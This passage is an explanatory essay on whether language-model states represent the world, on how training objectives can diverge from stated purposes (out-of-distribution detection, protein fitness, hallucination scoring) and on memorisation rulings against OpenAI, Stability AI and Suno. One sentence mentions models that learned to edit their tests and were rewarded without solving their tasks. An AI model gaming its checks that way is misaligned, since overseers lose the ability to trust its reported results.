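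Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply the theory to language models. Their starting point is a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up each word, but will find only more Chinese words. A network trained on text seems to be in the same position with its lists of numbers. The published version of the paper (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something outside language:

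- The state carries information about that thing, through a chain of causes.
- A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. This link is indirect, but so is most people's link to enriched uranium, which they know only from hearing or reading about it. They add that a state can meet both conditions in a system without a mind or any understanding, just as edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex presumably don't understand edges.

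Even the first condition can be disputed. Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people constantly write about things that are absent, long past or made up. The word "coconut" in a text is therefore poor evidence that a coconut was near the writer.

The second condition is harder to meet. The immediate function of a pretrained model's states is to help predict the next token, and the prediction succeeds if the text continues as predicted. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference fine-tuning can give the states a further function that concerns the world, and they suggest more tentatively that pretraining can too.

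### Does preference training select for truth?

The argument from fine-tuning starts with a simplified case in which judges always prefer the answer with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Internal states that help produce true answers survive training because they carry information about the facts, and so they have the function of tracking those facts. A model that still hallucinates can have such states, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

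Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, when pretraining is what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states represent anything, since very simple organisms can have states that do and a sophisticated system might have none.

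That answers Grindrod, but a more serious difficulty is that judges reward the answers they believe, which are not always true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings. If the judges are right about 95 of 100 questions, a model that always gives the true answer wins their approval 95 times, while one that gives the answer they believe wins it 100 times, so training favours their beliefs over the truth on the other five questions.

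The frog's case is different because a pellet doesn't feed a frog, however much it looks like a fly, so the benefit that explains the frog's brain activity came from real flies. But a false answer that the judges believe gets as much approval as a true one. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes the related complaint that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas language models get their connection to the world secondhand, from human raters.

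The training step depends only on the judges' ratings. A defender could say that the judges' beliefs matter only because they are usually true, but that explains why developers trust the judges.

The objection has less force when nobody's opinion sets the reward. When a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, a correct answer earns the reward even if every human expert would have rejected it. The same problem can return if the checker is faulty, since training then favours whatever passes. The models that learned to edit their tests were rewarded without solving their tasks.

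### Does pretraining select for the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's other argument is that keeping track of the world is an efficient way to predict text. If people could phrase each of 100 facts in 1,000 ways, memorising every sentence would take 100,000 entries, but storing the facts and the phrasings separately would take only 1,100. A network with limited capacity should therefore tend to learn the facts.

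They connect this to the link between cross-entropy and compression. However, cross-entropy does not count the size of the model that does the compressing, so a network large enough to memorise all 100,000 sentences could match the other network's loss on them. The pressure to store facts separately comes from limited capacity and inductive bias. This is only a minor problem for teleosemantics, which is based on the whole history of selection, but it means that the loss formula does not determine what a state represents.

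Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, whose predicted moves depend on internal states that record the board. They conclude that training gave those states the function of carrying information about the board. They expect this only in limited domains such as games, which have fixed rules and a clear standard of success, because general text has few such constraints.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* takes the opposite view of pretrained models, that their states represent statistics about which words occur together. The two sides can agree on every fact about training. The state helped because it carried information about the board, the board determined the legal moves, and those moves were the next tokens. They disagree about which link in this chain the state is about. The frog example has a similar chain, from the dark speck to the fly to the meal, and theorists of content have long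 disagreed about how to choose a link. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the general worry about choosing as misguided, because they treat theories of content as scientific explanations. But the two sides here are arguing over that choice, between a board and a pattern of tokens.

On their account, CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, is a doubtful case because its objective rewards only correct matching. The account also implies that SayCan, a system in which a language model directs a robot, gains nothing from the robot's body, because nobody trained the language model further on the results of the robot's actions. But a system fine-tuned on whether its actions succeed does acquire new functions, according to the account.

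The conclusion about SayCan follows from the theory, but the conclusion about CLIP is harder to reconcile with the argument about Othello. Checking whether a picture contains a dog helps to match it with a caption about a dog, much as tracking the board helps to predict a move. If an objective defined only over tokens can select for states about a board, it isn't clear why one defined only over pictures and captions couldn't select for states about dogs.

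Selection history also matters more to what a network's states represent than anything inside the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model. It would give the same answers, but they say its states would represent nothing, because no process selected them. In a variant, pretraining alone happens to produce the same parameters that another model reached through pretraining and fine-tuning. States that get their content from fine-tuning in the fine-tuned model would lack that content in the model that was only pretrained, and examining the two networks could not reveal this difference.

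### Structure that the model uses

Other accounts base content on what a model's states do now. On structural accounts, a set of states represents a set of things when relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, for instance, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of activity works like a map.

Williams gives examples from language models. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the names of similar colours produced similar activity in three text-only models, although the match with human colour perception was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark found that some directions in a model's activity followed the order of historical events.

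Mirroring the structure of some things is not enough to make a model's states about them, because such matches are too easy to find. Any three internal states, ranked from least to most active, can be paired with three towns ordered from west to east, so that "more active" mirrors "further east". Williams therefore requires that the model exploit the correspondence. The model must use the structure to perform a task, and its success must depend on how closely the structure matches the relevant things. A correspondence may also be a by-product. If the structure of colour words in text resembles the structure of colours, a model could use the structure of the words and match that of the colours by accident.

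Experiments that alter a state and watch the result can help rule out accidents, but they can't identify the model's task. The task matters because success at predicting text may depend only on the structure of the text, whereas success at answering questions about colours also depends on the colours themselves. Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text represent things in the world, but the main obstacle is that their tasks are confined to text. One way to identify a model's task is to look at what its training selected for, but then what its states are about would again depend on its history.

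### Functions that come from use

A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes to identify the task from people's intentions instead. An AI system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict tokens.

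The difficulty is getting from the function of the whole system to the functions of its parts. The philosopher Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of an opaque neural network cannot get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers don't know what the components do. The abstract gives Roman concrete as a counterexample. The concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but forming them is a function of the minerals because it helps the concrete withstand the sea, as the Romans wanted. Likewise, an internal state has the function of tracking a fact if tracking it is how the state helps the system do what people use it for. If the state fails to track the fact, it misrepresents it.

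This suits researchers who study the internals of networks, since they usually want to explain how a model performs its current tasks and where it will fail. It also means that the network that arose by chance has content as soon as someone uses it.

However, it makes content depend on things outside the network in a different way. If one company uses a model to check facts and another uses an identical copy to write fiction, the same internal state could have a different function in each. And if any use gives a program a function, someone who asks an Othello program about the weather gives it the function of forecasting. Its bad forecasts would then be malfunctions, when the obvious explanation is that the person misused it.

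Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, raises this problem of misuse for scientific models in general. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing the map, because it represents Lisbon however it is used. Similarity doesn't determine what the map represents either, since an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. Ruyant favours the view that norms of appropriate use, set by makers or by established practice, determine what a model represents.

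Ruyant asks what a language model as a whole represents when people use it like a map, to learn about something else. The answer is a class of "appropriate" texts that its developers have constructed. Before training, they remove repeated paragraphs, exclude texts with blacklisted words, and filter out pages that differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then adds deliberate biases towards the kind of answer they want. Even a model that reached the optimum of cross-entropy would match this edited collection, which differs noticeably from language as people actually use it.

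On this account, a chatbot's answer is an imaginary example of an appropriate text, and a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction. The fiction can have real effects when someone adopts it. A resignation letter from a chatbot is only an example until an employee signs and submits it.

### What Othello-GPT's board state is about

Othello-GPT is a convenient case because researchers know so much about it. Applied to its board state, and to the state of an identical network that arose by chance, the accounts give different answers:

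| Account | Othello-GPT's board state is about | In the chance copy, the state is about |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | the board | nothing |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | which moves tend to follow which | nothing |
| Williams | the board, if success depends on matching it | the same, if a network can have a task without a history |
| Deployment functions | the board, if tracking it helps the network do what people use it for | the same, once people use the network |

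Ruyant's account has no entry because it is about the network as a whole. On this account, the network would represent the kind of game record its makers count as acceptable.

It is also unclear what "the board" refers to. A computer program generated the training games, so there were no physical boards for the network's states to represent, and at most a record of each position in the program's memory. If the states do represent positions, they need not do so as a spectator would. For example, the network sorts discs into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Reflecting on their paper after its publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of models' states match human concepts poorly or not at all.

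The accounts also disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose the network's state marks an empty square as occupied, but the moves it predicts are all legal. The state is wrong if it is about the board, but not if it is about which moves follow which and the probabilities are right. Some of the networks that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned to output the board made errors much like this. For Williams, such a case is evidence that the network's success did not depend on matching the whole board, so the state may represent something coarser, such as the set of legal moves.

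## Judging a stated purpose against what the objective rewards

People can disagree about what a model's states represent and still agree on whether it does its job. To judge whether a training objective suits a stated purpose, it helps to ask four questions in order:

1. What is the objective's optimum?
2. Would a model at that optimum serve the purpose?
3. Does training reach the optimum, and if not, what does it produce instead?
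4. How does the trained model do on tests of the purpose itself, outside the training task?

An image generator trained by denoising would only copy its training pictures if it reached the optimum of its objective. Training stops short of that optimum, and the resulting images are mostly new. Someone who considered only the optimum would have expected a useless product. When a model falls short of its purpose, lowering the loss further helps only if the optimum would serve that purpose.

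### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A program that reads X-rays should detect when someone gives it a photograph of a cat. One old proposal is to train a generative model on X-rays and reject any input that the model assigns a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained normalising flows on one collection of pictures and measured the likelihood of another under the trained models. The table gives the average bits per pixel value, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

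| Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers an average log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher, summed over a picture's 3,072 pixel values, than it gave new CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles. Variational autoencoders and a model that predicts pixels one at a time behaved the same way. Averaging five flows did not help, and neither would stopping training early, because house numbers scored higher throughout training. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.

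A Gaussian shows how this can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose every pixel value in the familiar data is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned exactly that. On other data with mean 0 and variance $v$, its average log density per value is

$$-\tfrac12\log 2\pi - \tfrac{v}{2}$$

which rises as $v$ falls. Data with a variance of 0.25 score 0.375 nats per value more than the familiar data, or 1,152 nats over a whole picture.

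Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation for real pictures is similar. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. Summed over the picture, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For flows that stretch space by the same factor everywhere, a second-order approximation puts the average advantage of house numbers at

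$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent distribution, the $\alpha$s depend on the network's parameters, and the other numbers are the gaps between the variances. No term can be negative, so training cannot reverse which pictures get the higher likelihood. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicted that making pictures greyer would raise their likelihood. Pictures of a single flat colour scored best, at 0.589 bits.

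Even the optimum would not fully serve the purpose. With a finite training set, it would accept only copies of the training pictures, so it would reject a new picture of a dog as readily as one of a house number. With unlimited data, it would catch anything that never occurs among the familiar pictures, but as the Gaussian shows, it could still rank unusual inputs above usual ones.

A detector could instead flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. That would work for the Gaussian, where the scores of familiar pictures have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. It is less reliable for real pictures. A flow trained on ImageNet gave CIFAR-10 only slightly higher likelihoods than ImageNet, so the detector would miss most CIFAR-10 pictures.

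Nalisnick and colleagues mention two early remedies by other researchers, one that showed the model examples of unfamiliar inputs during training and one that used the disagreement among several models. Detectors now more often avoid pixel likelihoods. They pass the input through a network trained for another task, such as classification, and measure how far the input's internal representation is from those of familiar inputs. This works better when the network's features separate the things people care about. Whether they do has to be tested on the kinds of input the detector will receive.

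If the same flow were meant for compressing pictures, using few bits for house numbers would be a success.

### Predicting which protein variants work

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. Changing one letter may have no effect or may stop the protein working. Because evolution removes many of the variants that don't work, researchers train generative models on related proteins from many species and score a variant by

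$$\log \frac{p(\text{variant})}{p(\text{original})}$$

A very negative score predicts a harmful change. Such scores are accurate enough to predict laboratory measurements and the risk of disease in humans.

Weinstein, Amin and colleagues, in *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness*, questioned whether fitness (how well a variant works) can be inferred from probability. A sequence can be common because it works well, or because many living species inherited it from the same ancestor and have had little time to change.

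Suppose two positions in a protein can each hold A or B, and all four combinations work equally well. Half of today's species descend from an ancestor with AA and half from one with BB, and few have mutated at either position since. A flexible model can learn any distribution over the four combinations, while a restricted one must treat the two positions as independent.

| | AA | BB | AB | BA | Loss (nats) |
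|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of species | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | |
| Flexible model | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 1.018 |
| Restricted model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.386 |

The flexible model reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy but makes AB nine times less likely than AA, as if AB were defective. The restricted model has a higher cross-entropy but gets the fitness exactly right, because it cannot represent the correlation left by ancestry.

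The same percentages could come from a protein in which AB and BA really do work badly, in which case the flexible model would be the better guide. Weinstein and colleagues proved that sequence data alone cannot in general separate fitness from ancestry, so more sequences would not settle which case this is.

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the distribution of the data. In the example, the restricted model is useful because it is misspecified. To see whether this happens with real proteins, Weinstein and colleagues used a very flexible model to find which distributions were plausible given the data, and compared these with existing fitness models on over 100 sets of sequences. They concluded that a perfect density estimate would predict fitness poorly, and that existing models do well because they are misspecified.

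Protein language models, which learn from many families of proteins at once, show a similar pattern. In the widely used ESM-2 family, the model with 650 million parameters predicts measured effects of mutations slightly better on average than the one with 15 billion, although the larger model is better at its training task. Hou and colleagues reported in 2025 that predictions are usually best when a model gives the original protein a moderate likelihood. When that likelihood is very high, the model tends to rate nearly every mutation as harmful. This problem involves overconfidence as well as ancestry, so the ESM-2 results do not confirm Weinstein's explanation in particular. They do show that the model with the lowest loss may not be the best at predicting mutation effects, so developers need laboratory measurements of variants to choose between models.

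### Answering truthfully

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state plausible falsehoods. When asked to give a researcher's birthday only if it knew the date, the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces such errors and that they persist because of how people score models.

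Their analysis of pretraining assumes that the training text contains no errors. An optimal model would then make no errors, whether it copied the training text or matched the distribution that produced it. Errors arise because a trained model also assigns probability to statements it has not seen, and it cannot always distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

To make this precise, let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible false ones. A test consists half of text from the training distribution and half of random false statements. The language model can act as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal E|$. If the classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of the test, the language model's own rate of false statements satisfies

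$$\text{error rate} \ge 2e - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output that the classifier accepts. The argument has two parts:

- Each false statement that the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test. The model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the model produces it more than twice as often.
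- If the classifier rejects some share of real text, the model puts about the same total probability on rejected statements, to within $\delta$. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of that, and the rest is false. Real text is only half the test, so these mistakes also count double.

Cross-entropy training tends to make $\delta$ small. If it were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would lower the loss. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the test and $\delta$ is zero, at least 19.5% of the model's statements are false.

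The classifier must do badly on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A result going back to Alan Turing estimates how many of these facts are missing from the training data. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern someone who appears only once, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people who don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to answer at least about 20% of birthday questions wrongly. Their exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower the bound to about 18% with 100 million training examples.

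Cross-entropy favours guessing a person's birthday over answering "I don't know", as long as the training texts usually give a date. Suppose the next text gives the birthday of someone new. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.9 nats on the date. A model that puts 90% on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of 8.2 nats.

Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but missing data can't be the reason, because the answer could be worked out from the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and got it right.

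Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests favor guessing. They usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. If a developer uses the same scoring as a training reward, a model maximizes its expected reward by always guessing.

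They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is positive only if $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3). A model that is 40% sure would score 0.4 on average by guessing under ordinary scoring, but −1.4 under this rule, so it does better to abstain.

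Kalai and colleagues accept one reply to the argument about pretraining, which is that hallucination is not inevitable. They give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no errors because it is not built to match the distribution of text. Their bound applies to models that are, but companies rarely release those models without fine-tuning, and Kalai and colleagues cite several fine-tuning methods that have reduced hallucinations.

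The argument about scoring is harder to assess. It shows how a model that maximised benchmark scores would behave, but those scores affect a model only if its developers train on them or use them to choose between versions. The paper supports the argument with a survey of benchmarks and does not test how changing the scoring affects hallucinations. A developer might also reply that users prefer an assistant that attempts an answer, and that a high penalty for wrong answers would produce one that abstains too often. Stating the confidence threshold in the question partly answers this objection, because the same model could then guess in a quiz and abstain in a hospital. But the model would need to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Searching the web helps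 with missing facts, though ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

A language model that reached the optimum of its pretraining objective on error-free text would be truthful, but training cannot get it there. Training can move a protein model towards its optimum, but a model at that optimum would predict fitness badly.

### Patterns or copies: two court cases

AI companies often say that their models learn patterns and do not keep copies. This is a claim about the trained model, and the training objective doesn't support it, because a model that fully maximized the likelihood of its training data would copy that data. Extraction tests on books have shown that whether a work can be recovered from a model depends on the work. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered the claim a week apart and reached opposite findings.

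The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine popular German songs. GEMA, which manages music authors' rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to the legal publisher Chambers, GEMA argued that the models stored the lyrics in their parameters and could reproduce them almost identically, and OpenAI replied that the models store no specific texts and only reflect statistical patterns.

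The Munich Regional Court found for GEMA against OpenAI. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with what the model produces from a simple prompt. Memorisation then counts as reproduction under German copyright law, because the work is physically fixed in the model and people can perceive it indirectly. Germany has an exception for text and data mining, but according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court applied it only to copies made while preparing the training data, not to training the model itself.

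OpenAI's description and the court's finding can both be true. A model that gives each word of a lyric a high probability, given the words before it, has learned a statistical pattern that is enough to write out the lyric. The court's test is whether the text can be recovered, and it does not require anything that looks like a stored file.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, in London. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and that Stability had imported it. Getty did not claim that the model contained its photographs, as the law firm William Fry points out. Wilkins (2025) reports in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that the court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article" under the relevant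 law. But it held that an infringing copy has to contain a copy, and that this model did not. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), the judge called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

The outcomes differ mainly because the parties argued different things. GEMA offered evidence that particular models had output particular lyrics, and the Munich court had to decide what that implied. Getty did not allege storage, so the London court had no such evidence to weigh and ruled on the meaning of a phrase in a British statute. Its finding is limited to Getty's works and the evidence at that trial. It would be wrong as a general description of Stable Diffusion, because researchers have extracted near-identical copies of other training pictures from the model.

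Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, published by The National Archives, the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", calling it a pure question of law. In 2026, Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the case was about to reach the Court of Appeal. An appeal on that question could change the law without changing the finding about what the model contains.

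On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled on the same issue for music, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, whose model generates songs. The judgment, LG München I (2026), records that the training recordings are not in the model as audio files, but the court prohibited Suno from storing the songs in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures". According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*, the presiding judge said that copyright could not disappear between training on a song and reproducing it recognisably. Suno said the ruling misrepresented its technology and that it was considering an appeal.

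GEMA prompted the model with each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style. It used the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 4 times for "Mambo No. 5", then submitted the most striking results. Because of this selection, the results are a poor measure of how often users would get a copy. The selection matters much less for showing that the model had memorised the songs, because the prompts contained no melody. Each use of a prompt produces two recordings, so even one match among the 352 recordings for "Atemlos" would be a rate of about 0.3%, and a recognisable tune is very unlikely to arise by chance that often.

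The ruling also covers training in the United States, which the law firm Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls a first in Europe. The EU's highest court has not yet decided a related case about Google's Gemini. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that the court's adviser has suggested Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright. That opinion concerns a system's outputs, so it may not settle what counts as a copy inside a model.

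### Can a loss refute a purpose?

One could object to the whole procedure because a purpose belongs to the people who design or use a model. A loss is only a formula, so it can't show that they are wrong about what they want. The account of deployment functions, for instance, bases a chatbot's function on what people use it for, regardless of what its training rewarded.

The objection is right about statements of intent. "We built this to answer truthfully" can be true of a model that answers falsely half the time. But those false answers are failures because the model's purpose is to answer truthfully. Without a purpose, we couldn't choose the tests in the last of the four questions, or say whether a low number of bits for house numbers is good or bad.

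The claim "this model answers truthfully" describes what the model does, so people can check it. The loss alone isn't enough to refute the claim, because the trained model may be far from the optimum. But examining the loss can show that a good score on the objective doesn't guarantee that a model serves its purpose. For protein fitness, even a perfect score doesn't guarantee it.

Many product descriptions mix intentions with assurances. "Designed to create new images" states an intention, but a customer will probably read it as an assurance that the images are new. How often the model copies affects only whether the assurance is true.

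The choice of objective can be evidence of what developers intend. If they say they want a model to admit ignorance but keep rewarding lucky guesses even though they know of a workable alternative, people may reasonably doubt how much they want this. The evidence is weak if the alternative is expensive or untested. Developers may also not have noticed the mismatch, which is easy to miss when the loss is falling.

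When users' purposes differ from the makers', someone has to decide whose purpose counts. In the Suno case, the parties disputed whether the company or the user was responsible for the generated songs. The court decided that the company was responsible because it controlled every step before the output.
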